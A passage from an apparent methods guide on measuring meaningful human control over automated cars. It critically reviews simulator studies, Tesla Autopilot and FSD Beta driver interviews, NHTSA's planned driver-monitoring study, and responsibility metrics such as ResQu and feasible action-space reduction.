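The written prediction in the fourth step does the most to keep the assessor honest. Without it, the assessor could easily have presented the link between slow reactions and a sense of control as unsurprising, since relaxed drivers are often confident. The steps leave out practical choices that can also change the result. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies*, a review of simulator research on automated driving, covers some of them, including whom to recruit, what to tell participants beforehand and how much practice to give them.

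### Firefighters, robots and the lowest score

Ratings can be high when understanding is poor, so it helps to test what people know. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) did this with 72 people who supervised a software agent in simulated fires. The tasks drew on the Rotterdam Fire Brigade's work with a real firefighting robot. Participants had up to 15 minutes to search 14 offices and rescue the victims, which involved decisions such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured person.

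Each participant worked with two agents that predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from zero to six. One agent handed the participant decisions it rated above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. Participants could always take a decision back from an agent or give one to it.

The researchers paused each task twice and asked questions about the fire and about the agent's behaviour. They then combined five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

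control = the lowest of (sense of operational control, awareness of the situation, understanding of the agent, share of correct interventions, understanding of moral responsibility).

This avoids a problem with Calvert and Mecacci's score, which was a sum, so strong tracking could make up for absent tracing. Here, someone who feels fully responsible but gets every question about the agent wrong scores zero.

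Scores were higher with the agent that left about 71% of decisions to people than with the one that left about 19%. Understanding of the agent was the most common weak point and determined the final score in 39% of cases. Only 53% of participants noticed that the two agents differed, and many of the others presumably did not realise how much the more autonomous agent was deciding for them.

Some of the difference in scores may follow from the scoring rules. A participant who never intervened would get full marks for interventions with the less autonomous agent, because it already passed on every decision that the researchers thought a person should make. With the more autonomous agent, the same participant would lose marks for every decision between 4.2 and 5.0 that they failed to take back. Interventions set the final score in about 1% of cases with the less autonomous agent and 19% with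 the more autonomous one. A system that hands over the right decisions unprompted arguably does make control easier, but the score then partly measures the agent's settings, so an assessor should not read it purely as a measure of the person's ability.

Taking the lowest score also assumes that the five scales are comparable. If a high score is harder to get on the quiz about the agent than on the survey about responsibility, understanding can look like the weak point even when people understand the agent well.

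The scoring method came from an earlier discussion with five experts, which Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman analysed in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (2024). The experts wanted assessors to look at all the individual scores because a single total hides the cause of a problem. An overloaded operator who fails only at intervening could have a lower total than an inexperienced one who is mediocre at three things, yet be easier to help. The researchers suggest that the quiz and the record of interventions could also work in a driving simulator if the automation sometimes makes mistakes. An assessor could pause the commuter's simulated drive beside the vans and ask what the car is about to do.

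### What the laboratory adds and what it removes

In the Delft study, 24 drivers faced 192 silent failures in about five and a half hours of combined driving. Staging such failures with unprotected motorcyclists would be unethical, and waiting for as many on public roads might take years.

Laboratory experiments can also show cause and effect. Every driver used both kinds of steering in random order, so differences between cautious and careless people cannot explain why one mode did better. But this design does not show why steering conflict is linked to how understood drivers felt. Conflict may make drivers feel misunderstood, or drivers who already disagree with the car may push harder and then rate it lower. An experimenter would have to vary the wheel's resistance at random to separate these explanations.

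The same design removes much of what makes supervision difficult. The Delft drivers were warned that failures might happen, and then met one roughly every 103 seconds. The commuter may supervise her car for months without a serious failure. She has time to get bored, to learn that the car is usually right and to start thinking about work. A run of less than two minutes is too short for any of this. If she reacts too late, someone may also be hurt, which cannot happen in a simulator.

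These limits are common in the field. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), a simulator study of how people resume driving after texting, also tested mostly young students in short sessions on a straight road with no other traffic. The researchers warn that people may behave differently after longer periods of driving or texting.

Drivers in a laboratory experiment may perform better or worse than they would on the road. They are alert and expect trouble, so if most of them fail even then, an assessor has good reason to doubt the design. But a simulator can also make them slower, for instance because the controls are unfamiliar or because a screen shows them less than a windscreen would.

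### From the simulator to the motorway

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared transfers of control in a simulator and on the road. In the simulator, 26 people drove a car with automated steering and speed control. Another 12 drove a Tesla with Autopilot on English motorways, with a safety driver beside them. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a message and a recorded voice asked drivers either to take control or to hand it to the car. There was no emergency, and drivers could wait until they thought it was safe.

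| Median time | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| To take control from the car | 4.56 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| To hand control to the car | 4.20 seconds | 3.18 seconds |

The difference of about one and a half seconds in taking control matters because a car at the motorway limit of 70 mph covers around 46 metres in that time. Greater perceived risk on the road may have made people quicker, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. For insurance reasons, the Tesla drivers had also completed extra driver training and used driver assistance before.

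Researchers distinguish between absolute validity, where a simulator gives the same numbers as the road, and relative validity, where it gives the same direction or relative size of an effect. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that their simulator lacked absolute validity but that there was strong evidence for its relative validity. They rely mainly on a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road.

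This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Different people drove in the two settings, so the researchers sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before comparing them. Two lists sorted this way will almost always correlate strongly. The result does suggest that the times had a similar spread, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow, but it cannot show that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on a motorway.

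The study also did not test two designs in both settings, which would be the most useful check for an assessor choosing between them. The closest comparison is between taking control and handing it over. Taking control was slower than handing it over in the simulator but slightly quicker on the road. These differences are small and may mean nothing, but they do not strengthen the case for relative validity.

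Exact takeover times do not carry over from the simulator to the road. The finding that a few drivers are very slow does seem to carry over, since the slowest takeover took almost 26 seconds in the simulator and over 15 on the road. An average would hide those drivers in either setting. A large advantage for one design over another may well carry over too, but this study gives little direct evidence of it.

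The evidence from ratings is mixed. Eriksson and colleagues found no significant difference in reported workload or in how useful and satisfying people found the automation, although a study with groups this small could easily miss one. *Portobello* (2024) compared a laboratory simulator with one that people used through a headset in a moving car on the road. Participants rated the automated car's performance at 4.35 on the road and 3.42 in the laboratory, where its driving seemed less smooth and its stops more abrupt, so a low rating in a simulator may reflect how the simulator brakes. They also felt that decisions on the road were more complex and more serious.

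None of this covers what happened to the Delft drivers, because the Tesla drivers heard a voice asking them to take over. The commuter will get no warning when her car overlooks a motorcyclist. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, also studied unhurried takeovers in real traffic, and note that earlier research had concentrated on urgent ones. Simulator studies have found that people respond late and swerve more aggressively after a period of automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, studied 17 participants on a test track because nobody knew how far those findings applied to real driving.

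### The regulator's next study

NHTSA also plans to use a simulator. In June 2026 it proposed a study of driver monitoring systems, according to the National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026). Conventional systems detect distraction from the direction of the driver's gaze and head. The study's prototype would also use heart rate, how the driver is handling the car and whether the driver glances at hazards. These extra measures could address the weakness investigators found in Ford's system, which missed a phone held in line with the road.

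NHTSA wants 48 people to complete four ten-minute drives each. While driving, they will read strings of numbers aloud from a tablet, so the researchers know when they are distracted. The first three drives will each include a safety-relevant event at a random point, and the last will require the driver to do something, such as brake, to avoid a collision. Participants will also rate how useful, annoying, predictable, accurate and well timed they found the monitoring. The agency invited comments on the plan until 10 August 2026.

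A simulator suits the first half of this plan because the researchers can repeat the same distraction and count how often each system detects it. The questions about annoyance are harder to answer in forty minutes. A driver who puts up with a dozen alerts during an afternoon at a laboratory may feel differently after three months of commuting, particularly if most of the alerts were unnecessary.

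## Deciding what to measure

When a commuter drives to work, nobody plans the automation's mistakes as a researcher would in a laboratory. A month of her driving produces millions of readings of speed, steering and gaze, none of which directly measures control. The assessor therefore has to decide beforehand which readings would count as evidence for or against her having meaningful human control over the car.

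### Six things to check

The definition and the four properties from Delft reduce to six requirements. For each one, the table lists a measure from logs or video, a question for users, and a result that would count as failure. The numbers are illustrations for the commuter's street, not published standards. A *needed intervention* is a situation in which harm or a rule violation would have followed if the human had not acted, whether or not she did.

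| Requirement | Logs or video | Users' reports | Counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stays within its intended conditions | Share of automated driving outside the listed roads, speeds and weather | Where and when drivers say they use it | The automation stays on outside the list without warning the driver |
| It acts as the relevant people expect | Clearance from vans when people are unloading | Moments when the car should have acted differently | Less than the agreed clearance in over 5% of such passes |
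| The user understands it | Whether she gets ready before situations the car handles badly | Her predictions of what the car will do, checked against what it does | More than one in ten predictions about safety is wrong |
| The user is able to intervene in time | Time she takes to respond, against the time available | Occasions when she noticed a problem late | She responds too late or not at all in over 5% of needed interventions |
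| The user has the authority to do so | Whether the car yields when she steers, brakes or switches it off | Whether she believes she may override it, and whether it has resisted her | The car blocks or delays a deliberate, safe input |
| Someone knows they are responsible, and records allow tracing | Share of sampled events that an outsider can reconstruct | What the driver and a named person at the maker each say they answer for | Nobody accepts responsibility for an event, or the records cannot explain it |

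Ability and authority have separate rows because a car can pass on one and fail on the other. For example, a car that resists an attentive driver's inputs fails on authority.

Asking the driver is not enough to assess the last row. George and colleagues acknowledge that their statement about feeling responsible covered only drivers' awareness, not whether anyone could later trace an outcome to a person. To check whether that is possible, the assessor can pick a dozen uneventful passes and try to establish, for each one, whether the automation was on, which software version was running, and who decided that the car would keep to the middle of its lane.

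Logs can conflict with users' own reports. In the Delft simulator, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control. When this happens, the assessor should keep both results instead of averaging them, and judge ability by the logs.

### Whose expectations?

The second row depends on what people expect of the car. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) treats the "reasons" in the tracking condition as expectations, meaning the considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. If a driver expects the car to obey the traffic rules, the car tracks that expectation by obeying them. This makes tracking easier to test, because people can state their expectations and assessors can check a log to see whether the car met them.

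But "expect" can also mean "predict". After three months the commuter expects her car to pass vans at forty centimetres, though she still thinks it ought to leave a metre. If the assessor asks whether the car did what she expected, she will say yes, and the assessor will miss the failure. It is better to ask whether the car did what it should have done, and to keep questions about prediction for the row on understanding.

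Other people have expectations of the car too. The van crew want room to open a door, the oncoming cyclist wants the car to stay on its own side, and the regulator wants it to keep to the speed limit. The assessor should write each expectation as a separate test that names the person or group who holds it, such as "van crew: at least a metre when someone is unloading". Averaging the results would hide whose expectations the car fails to meet. A car that satisfies the driver on every pass and the van crew on none would score 50%, the same as a car that satisfies each of them half the time.

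Where the street is too narrow to satisfy both the van crew and the cyclist, whoever sets the standard has to say beforehand what the car should do. For example, the car might meet the standard if it slows to walking pace whenever it can't leave a metre of space.

### A trip or a single event?

George and colleagues calculated most of their behavioural measures over a whole run and found few links between behaviour and drivers' ratings. They suspect that drivers judge particular moments, such as a correction that felt forceful or a return to the lane that came too early, and they recommend measuring those moments. Their evidence for this is only suggestive, since it comes largely from written answers.

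Suppose a car usually keeps 1.5 metres from the nearest object during a thirty-minute commute. Six seconds at forty centimetres would lower its average clearance for the trip by less than half a centimetre, which is too little for any sensible threshold on that average to detect.

The basic unit of measurement should be an event, such as a car passing a parked van, beginning thirty metres before the van and ending when the car has cleared it. The assessor has to include passes in which the driver did nothing. If she collects only those in which the driver took over, she will leave out every pass in which the driver should have taken over but didn't.

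Trips are still useful for counting hours and kilometres, and for context, such as how long the driver has gone without having to act. The assessor also has to record which driver each event came from, because two hundred passes by one commuter are much weaker evidence about drivers in general than one pass each by two hundred drivers.

Measuring authority requires neither unit, because authority depends mostly on the design. An engineer can test once per software version whether the car yields to the driver.

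### Setting thresholds before seeing the data

Some thresholds determine what the assessor counts. In one of the Delft steering modes, a takeover began when the driver's turning force on the wheel exceeded 0.2 newton metres, so a force of 0.15 did not count as a takeover. If a manufacturer doubled the threshold, its cars would record fewer takeovers even if drivers steered the same way. George and colleagues likewise counted a steering reversal only if the wheel had turned by more than one degree. Two assessors who use different thresholds cannot compare their counts.

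Other thresholds determine whether the car fails, so the assessor should write them down before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the car left less than a metre on 7% of passes with people unloading. An assessor who has already seen this figure can find equally good reasons for a limit of 5%, which the car would fail, and one of 10%, which it would meet.

She can base the limit on the law, the space a door needs to open, or how careful drivers manually drive the same street. A small pilot can help her set it, provided she leaves the pilot data out of the final analysis. She should also decide how to handle missing recordings. If a camera fails in heavy rain and she drops those passes, she removes some of the conditions in which the automation is most likely to perform poorly.

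A limit fixed in advance can still be a bad one, so the assessor should publish the full distribution of results. Readers who would have set a different limit can then see what difference it makes.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The table doesn't specify which parts of the driver's job to examine. *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) offers one way to choose, by dividing the behaviour that driving demands into three kinds. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that takes little thought, such as holding a lane. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a familiar situation and applying a known rule, such as giving way. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do when no known rule fits.

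Heikoop and colleagues used earlier research and European standards for driver skills and road rules to categorise the behaviour that automated driving requires of people. The skill- and rule-based behaviour required fell quickly and unevenly as automation increased, while the knowledge-based behaviour required rose. The researchers conclude that higher levels of automation currently require behaviour that people cannot feasibly provide.

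An assessor can derive measures from this by asking what kind of behaviour each task on the commuter's street still requires of her.

| Behaviour | What the commuter still has to do | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Steer smoothly round an open door after taking over | Steering reversals in the next ten seconds, compared with her driving by hand |
| Rule-based | Recognise that people are unloading and give them the agreed room | Share of such passes on which she corrects a clearance that is too small |
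| Knowledge-based | Work out that the car makes no allowance for doors, and what else it may ignore | Predictions about a street layout that she has not yet met with the automation on |

A car's logs record a lot about steering but almost nothing about what the driver has worked out. An assessor who measures whatever the car records will therefore concentrate on the behaviour that automation has made less necessary. She can use the framework to spot this problem, but the framework is based on literature and official standards, so it can't show how well real drivers meet the demands it describes.

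### How much of the outcome came from the person?

So far the measures concern whether a person could act. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, instead try to calculate how much of what a system does comes from the person. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an outcome *Z*,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

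A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is already certain has an entropy of 0. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z).

Y₁ to Yₘ are the data the automation gathered, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once all of these are known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. For a system that gives a single recommendation *Y* and leaves the decision to a person, the formula reduces to H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

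Imagine a clerk who decides on applications with the help of a program. The program recommends approval half the time, and the clerk follows it in 95% of cases whichever way it points. Half of all applications end in approval, so the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty. Once the recommendation is known, what remains is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

The clerk's share is therefore 0.29 ÷ 1 = 0.29. If she followed the program 99% of the time, her share would be about 0.08.

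However, the clerk may have read every file and agreed with the program because it was right. A colleague who reads nothing and overrides the program in a random one in twenty cases would also score 0.29, and another who ignores the program and tosses a coin would get the maximum score of 1.

One reply is that the formula measures causal contribution, not merit. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon system whose operator makes the best use of the automation's advice. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%, even though the operator made the final decision. A low share shows that the person's presence changed little, which is worth knowing before calling the person a safeguard.

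A higher human share is not always better. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the shares people took and with their own sense of their contribution, except when people were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. These people relied on the system too little, so their share was higher than it should have been.

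For a single decision, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose an additional score that deals with the objection more directly:

reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action).

Here *U* is the expected value of an action, given what the person knew at the time. Someone who rightly agrees with the automation scores 1, as does someone who makes the best choice but is unlucky. In one example, a system raises an alarm, but the person's own evidence points strongly the other way, leaving an 8% chance that the alarm is genuine. The person rejects the alarm, and it turns out to be genuine. The decision still scores 1, so the measure helps avoid judging decisions in hindsight.

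The score depends on the units in which the assessor expresses costs and benefits. In Douer and Meyer's example of a close call, the slightly worse option scores 0.78. Multiplying every cost and benefit by ten would lower that score to about 0.09, even though the decision would be the same. The assessor has to fix this scale in advance, like any other threshold.

The human share is still a poor measure of the commuter's control. Her car always selects the same action, keeping to the middle of its lane, so its selection explains none of the variation in what happens. If she steers away from a van once in a thousand passes, the simple formula gives her a share of 1. The full formula also includes the car's sensor data. If she steers away exactly when the sensors register an open door, those data predict the outcome perfectly and her share drops to 0, even though the car would have done nothing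 about the door. Douer and Meyer's weapon example uses the simple formula and assumes that person and machine observe uncorrelated features of the scene. That assumption is hard to defend when a driver and a camera observe the same street.

The human share is better suited to systems like the clerk's program, whose recommendations vary and whose logs record both the recommendation and the decision. But the formula assumes stable behaviour, so the assessor should calculate the share separately for the periods before and after people have learned to use the system. She should also check where the probabilities come from. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applied the model to a fault in a dairy, where operators estimated that they had a 0.9 chance of correctly judging whether a container held milk. In this model, more capable people have larger shares, so overconfident operators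 would inflate their own shares.

### How much room does the car leave other people?

A different approach starts with the people around the car. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, count the moves that one road user can make without a collision. They compare this with the number of moves that would have been available if another road user had done what the norms of the situation prescribe:

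reduction = (moves available under the norm − moves actually available) ÷ moves available under the norm.

In their simplest example, two agents share a lane on a grid. If the first follows the norm and stays put, the second has six safe moves. If the first moves towards the second, five remain, and the reduction is (6 − 5) ÷ 6 = 0.17. If the first moves away, the second has seven safe moves and the reduction is −0.17, which the researchers call courteous. A reduction of 1 means the first agent has left the second no safe move.

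Real movement is continuous rather than divided into squares, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count with the range of accelerations that avoid a collision. In one case, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's options, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1.

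This measure suits ordinary driving because it doesn't require a crash or a near miss. Time to collision is undefined when two paths never cross, as is usually the case when the commuter's car passes the vans. But when George and colleagues had two agents accelerate past each other on separate paths, each reduced the other's options, one by 0.2 and the other by 0.1. Suppose someone unloading a van would have twenty safe ways to move if the car left a metre of space, and has twelve when it leaves forty centimetres. The reduction is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4, even if nobody steps out.

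That result depends on the norm. If the norm prescribes keeping to the middle of the lane, the car scores 0 because it did exactly that. George and colleagues call the design of acceptable norms an open challenge. An assessor has to choose whose expectations to use before the measure can quantify how far the car departed from them. If several people are on the street, she also has to choose how to combine their scores. George and colleagues found that an agent's best action could depend on whether it minimised the average reduction or the reduction for the worst-affected person.

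The measure leaves out what anyone knew or intended. If two agents trap a third between them, each can score 0 because the other would have blocked the third anyway. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses this problem by extending the measure to groups. The measure also can't divide responsibility between the commuter and her automation, since both move the same car. An assessor could still use the idea for the row on ability by counting the combinations of steering and braking that would have avoided a collision at the moment the driver was first able to respond.

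### How proxies fail

Nobody can record attention or understanding directly, so assessors use indirect measures. Suryana and colleagues report that when Tesla gave some customers early access to Full Self-Driving Beta, it told them to keep their hands on the wheel and pay extra attention to the road. A sensor in the wheel can check only the first instruction. A driver can pass that check while planning a meeting in her head, or fail it while watching the road closely with her hands in her lap.

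A hand on the wheel can be weak evidence that a driver is paying attention. Suppose drivers touch the wheel in 95% of the minutes when they are attentive and in 90% of the minutes when they are not. If they are attentive half the time, a hand on the wheel raises the probability of attention from 50% to about 51%. The assessor can measure the real percentages by testing the sensor on a closed track with drivers who alternately watch the road and do a distracting task. She should repeat the test if the car begins to issue alerts when it detects no hand, because drivers may learn to rest a hand on the wheel to stop the alerts.

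Takeover counts don't measure whether drivers intervene when they need to. Imagine two drivers who each take over ten times in a thousand kilometres. The first needed to intervene five times, did so every time, and took over another five times as a precaution. The second needed to intervene twenty times, did so eight times, and took over twice as a precaution. The logs show ten takeovers for both, but the second driver missed twelve situations that could have ended in harm or a broken rule. To tell the two apart, reviewers have to use video and sensor data to identify when intervention was needed, then check whether the driver acted.

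An absence of steering is no better as a proxy, because a driver who never steers may be watching the road and agree with the automation's planned path. George and colleagues reasoned that if the car never leaves that path, the driver is relying on the automation completely. The assessor needs to measure something that only an attentive driver would do, such as glancing at the van's door before the car draws level, or correctly recalling a minute later whether anyone was standing beside the van.

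## Asking users about their ordinary experience

If a commuter's car passes some vans at a distance of forty centimetres and she doesn't intervene, the logs will show this, but only she can tell the assessor that she would have left a metre. People can reliably report what they wanted the car to do, but they are much less reliable about how closely they were watching the road.

### The Tesla interviews

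In 2025, Suryana and colleagues applied the tracking and tracing conditions to interviews with people who used partial (Level 2) automation in their own cars. The drivers used Tesla's Autopilot, meant mainly for highways, and most also had Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), which extended automated driving to city streets.

The 103 interviews took place online and lasted 78 minutes on average. Suryana and colleagues left out four German interviews to avoid translation errors and analysed the other 99. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which draws on the same interviews, describes how the researchers tried to limit the interviewer's influence. Drivers read the questions on their own screens and moved on when ready, while the interviewer mostly listened and asked follow-up questions.

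Suryana and colleagues began their five-step analysis by choosing to consider the expectations of drivers and the manufacturer. They assumed that drivers expected the system to prevent accidents and that the manufacturer expected it to meet safety standards. They looked for evidence of both expectations in four safety features: automatic emergency braking, forward and side collision warning, blind spot monitoring, and lane departure avoidance, which steers to keep the car in its lane. For tracing, they treated the driver as the responsible person because Tesla's instructions do.

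Under the study's criteria, a feature met the manufacturer's expectations if it behaved as Tesla says it should, and met the driver's if the driver felt safe and trusted it. For tracing, drivers had to accept responsibility for the driving, be able to take corrective action, and know that they must stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel.

In the third step, the researchers used a keyword search to find the relevant passages, because the interviewer had not asked about the four features one by one. A program removed punctuation and common words, then looked for combinations such as "emergency" and "braking" within 20 words of each other in the remaining text. The researchers used a language model that groups words by context to find possible additions, such as "urgent" and "deceleration". They did not need to search for passages on tracing, because the interviewer had asked directly about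 hands, alertness and readiness to intervene.

A keyword search misses people who describe the same thing in other words. A driver who says "the car stopped itself when a dog ran out" is describing emergency braking, but the sentence contains none of the keywords.

In the fourth step, the researchers used each passage about a feature to judge whether the feature worked as its maker describes and whether the driver felt safe and trusted it. For tracing, they grouped the answers into themes and kept those that at least five drivers mentioned. Finally, they picked quotations to illustrate each category.

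### Coding a complaint about parked vehicles

One of the quoted drivers described a street like the commuter's. The driver said that when vehicles are parked on the right, the car tries to stay in its lane but "comes far too close to the vehicles on the right hand side". The driver found this very unsafe and stressful.

The passage contains "maintain" and "lane", a pair on the search list for lane departure avoidance. The feature had kept the car in its lane without a collision, so the researchers coded it as working as intended. The driver felt unsafe, so they coded perceived safety and trust as negative. They recorded the case as "partially tracked" because the car had met the manufacturer's expectations but not the driver's.

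This improves on the car's own records, since a count of lane-keeping errors would show nothing wrong here. But the coding leaves out the people beside the parked vehicles, a gap Suryana and colleagues acknowledge when they recommend adding other road users. The tracking condition also depends on whether the car would have left more room if someone had been unloading. The complaint doesn't show this, but an interviewer could have asked.

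Suryana and colleagues did not apply the first code consistently. Another driver's car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane and drove straight through it. They note that the lane feature was working as intended, but they code it as not having done so. By the reasoning they used for the parked vehicles, this would also have been a partial success. They suggest that future studies have coders check one another's work, which should catch such cases.

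### What the features got right and wrong

The table gives examples that drivers reported for each feature.

| Feature | Worked as described, driver felt safe | Worked as described, driver was uneasy | Did not work as described, driver was uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Stopped for a vehicle the driver had not seen | Braked and hesitated in heavy traffic | Braked for no reason |
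| Collision warning | Alerted the driver to a car veering in from the next lane | Warned of a turning car some 200 metres ahead | Sounded repeatedly as the system kept rebooting |
| Lane departure avoidance | Held the lane on a 7,500-mile trip | Came too close to parked vehicles | Stayed in a turning lane and drove through it |
| Blind spot monitoring | Helped a driver with no peripheral vision on one side | One driver disliked where the warning symbol was | Sunlight blinded a camera |

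For lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring, over 80% of the coded instances were in the first column. Emergency braking and collision warning had a more even mix of successes and failures. Suryana and colleagues found no instance of a driver still feeling safe when a feature failed to work as described.

How reassuring that last result is depends on how they coded the interviews. A year earlier, in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) had searched the same interviews for driving tasks instead of safety features, asking whether the car had accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept its lane as the driver wanted. They found 13 instances in which drivers felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted: seven in braking, four in lane changing and two in accelerating. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot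 on the accelerator, ready to override any sudden braking.

The later coding uses feeling safe as a proxy for having one's expectations met, so it would count that driver's expectations as met. This is risky because perceived control can differ from actual control. An assessor should separately record what the driver wanted, what the car did and how the driver felt.

### Drivers who knew their duties

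On tracing, 39 drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it. Nineteen agreed that they had to maintain control and take responsibility. One said he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot.

The main finding is that drivers knew what Tesla required of them but did not always do it. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on which system was on, and 28 said their readiness to intervene did. They tended to watch FSD Beta closely because it made mistakes, and to relax with Autopilot because it seldom did. Seven said their attention varied on highways. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, and another rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted them to confirm they were there.

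The drivers were least attentive with the system they trusted most. This is plausible, and worrying for commuters, who drive familiar routes in cars that rarely do anything alarming. But some drivers said that Autopilot freed them to check their mirrors and the traffic around them.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither Autopilot nor FSD Beta fully satisfies the requirements of meaningful human control. The interviews give good reason to suspect this, but they can't show how often control was missing or for how many drivers.

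### Why 13 drivers became 63

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, had already analysed the same 103 interviews to answer different questions. They counted 63 drivers who mentioned one-handed driving, while the later study counted 13. They also counted 46 who described taking their eyes off the road, 21 who drove with no hands on the wheel, and 15 whose minds wandered or who dozed off. One driver had attached a tungsten bar to the wheel with Velcro so that the car would register a hand.

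Much of the gap probably comes from the questions each team used. Nordhoff and colleagues drew on more of the interview, including a question in which drivers chose a picture of where they put their hands. Suryana and colleagues relied on answers to "Do you typically keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times?" A driver with one hand on the wheel might well say yes, but that team's printed examples of driving with both hands include an answer that is just "I do".

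The counts show how many people mentioned something under a particular coding method, so it would be wrong to report that 13% of these drivers steered with one hand, or that three times as many used two. The counts also give every driver the same weight. One driver told Nordhoff and colleagues that he had taken over from FSD Beta 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, but he would count once, the same as someone who takes over once a month.

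The rule about five mentions could also hide disagreement about responsibility. Agreement is the only theme that Suryana and colleagues report under responsibility, but as many as four drivers could have rejected responsibility outright without appearing as a theme, and four such drivers would matter a great deal to the tracing condition. The 80 drivers other than the 19 who agreed may not have said anything clear on the subject. The question is missing from the published questionnaire, and the researchers inferred it from drivers who read it aloud before answering.

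### Who answered, and how far to believe them

Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through Tesla groups on social media and forums, and participants then referred others. Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users, partly for their high safety scores. Of the interviewees, 91% were men and 30% were engineers, and the average age was 43. Such people may know more about the system than most owners and be more forgiving of its faults. The interviews took place from February to June 2022, so they are also a poor guide to how later software behaves.

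Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews were not designed to assess meaningful human control and that the answers were not checked against recordings. They add that drivers speaking to a researcher may have given answers that sounded acceptable.

The question "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?" may have encouraged people to say yes, because it makes the right answer obvious. It is also hard to answer precisely, because "typically" allows exceptions that "at all times" rules out. In the online survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers said that they monitored their cars most of the time and that sleeping, texting and watching videos were among the things they did least. The paper notes that these answers contrast with studies and videos of drivers ignoring warnings and falling asleep. The studies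 and videos involved different people, so the contrast does not prove that the respondents misreported their behaviour, but it is a reason not to take such answers at face value.

A user's admission of inattention is usually better evidence than a denial. A driver has little to gain by telling a stranger that he works on a laptop at 45 miles an hour, though an enthusiast may exaggerate to show how good his car is. A driver who says she is always alert may be protecting her self-image, or may not know when her attention lapses. Forty-seven of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees said that Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, but they could not report things they had failed to notice.

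The same problem affects reports about the car. If blind spot monitoring fails to detect a vehicle and the driver never sees it either, nobody will mention it in an interview. Self-reports will therefore tend to undercount silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without warning the user.

### Is it enough to know your duty?

Suryana and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what their main finding means for tracing. In their results, they say drivers who know they must stay alert formally satisfy the tracing condition, even if their alertness varies, but in their discussion they list drivers' inconsistent behaviour as a failure of tracing.

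The original account supports the first reading, at least for drivers who break the rules deliberately, because it requires people to understand their responsibility but not to live up to it. The man with the tungsten bar seems to meet this requirement if he understands what his car might do while he looks elsewhere, and that understanding makes him blameworthy.

This doesn't mean he has meaningful human control. If he can't react in time, he lacks the ability to intervene, which is a separate requirement. An assessor who also records his neglect as a failure of tracing will count one fault twice and may wrongly conclude that nobody is responsible.

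Drivers whose attention drifts are a harder case. Suppose the commuter means to watch the road every morning, but after three uneventful months her mind wanders unintentionally. She knows the rule, but she may not know how quickly people stop paying attention to a machine that works, or that good intentions do little to prevent this. Someone can recite "stay alert" without understanding either the car or herself. On a demanding reading of the tracing condition, the commuter fails the requirement to understand.

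Tesla may understand how drivers' attention drifts much better than the drivers do. Suryana and colleagues treat the driver as the responsible person because Tesla says so, which leaves the company's part untested. That part deserves examination because some drivers know they are responsible and still let their attention drift. A sensible assessor would also interview the people who designed the car's attention checks and ask what they expected drivers to do after three months.

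Assessors should record separately whether each driver knows the duty, whether she understands what makes it hard to fulfil, and whether she was fulfilling it on the drive in question. An interview can establish whether she knows the duty and give some evidence of whether she understands the difficulty, but checking whether she fulfilled it requires evidence from the drive itself.

### Writing questions for each condition

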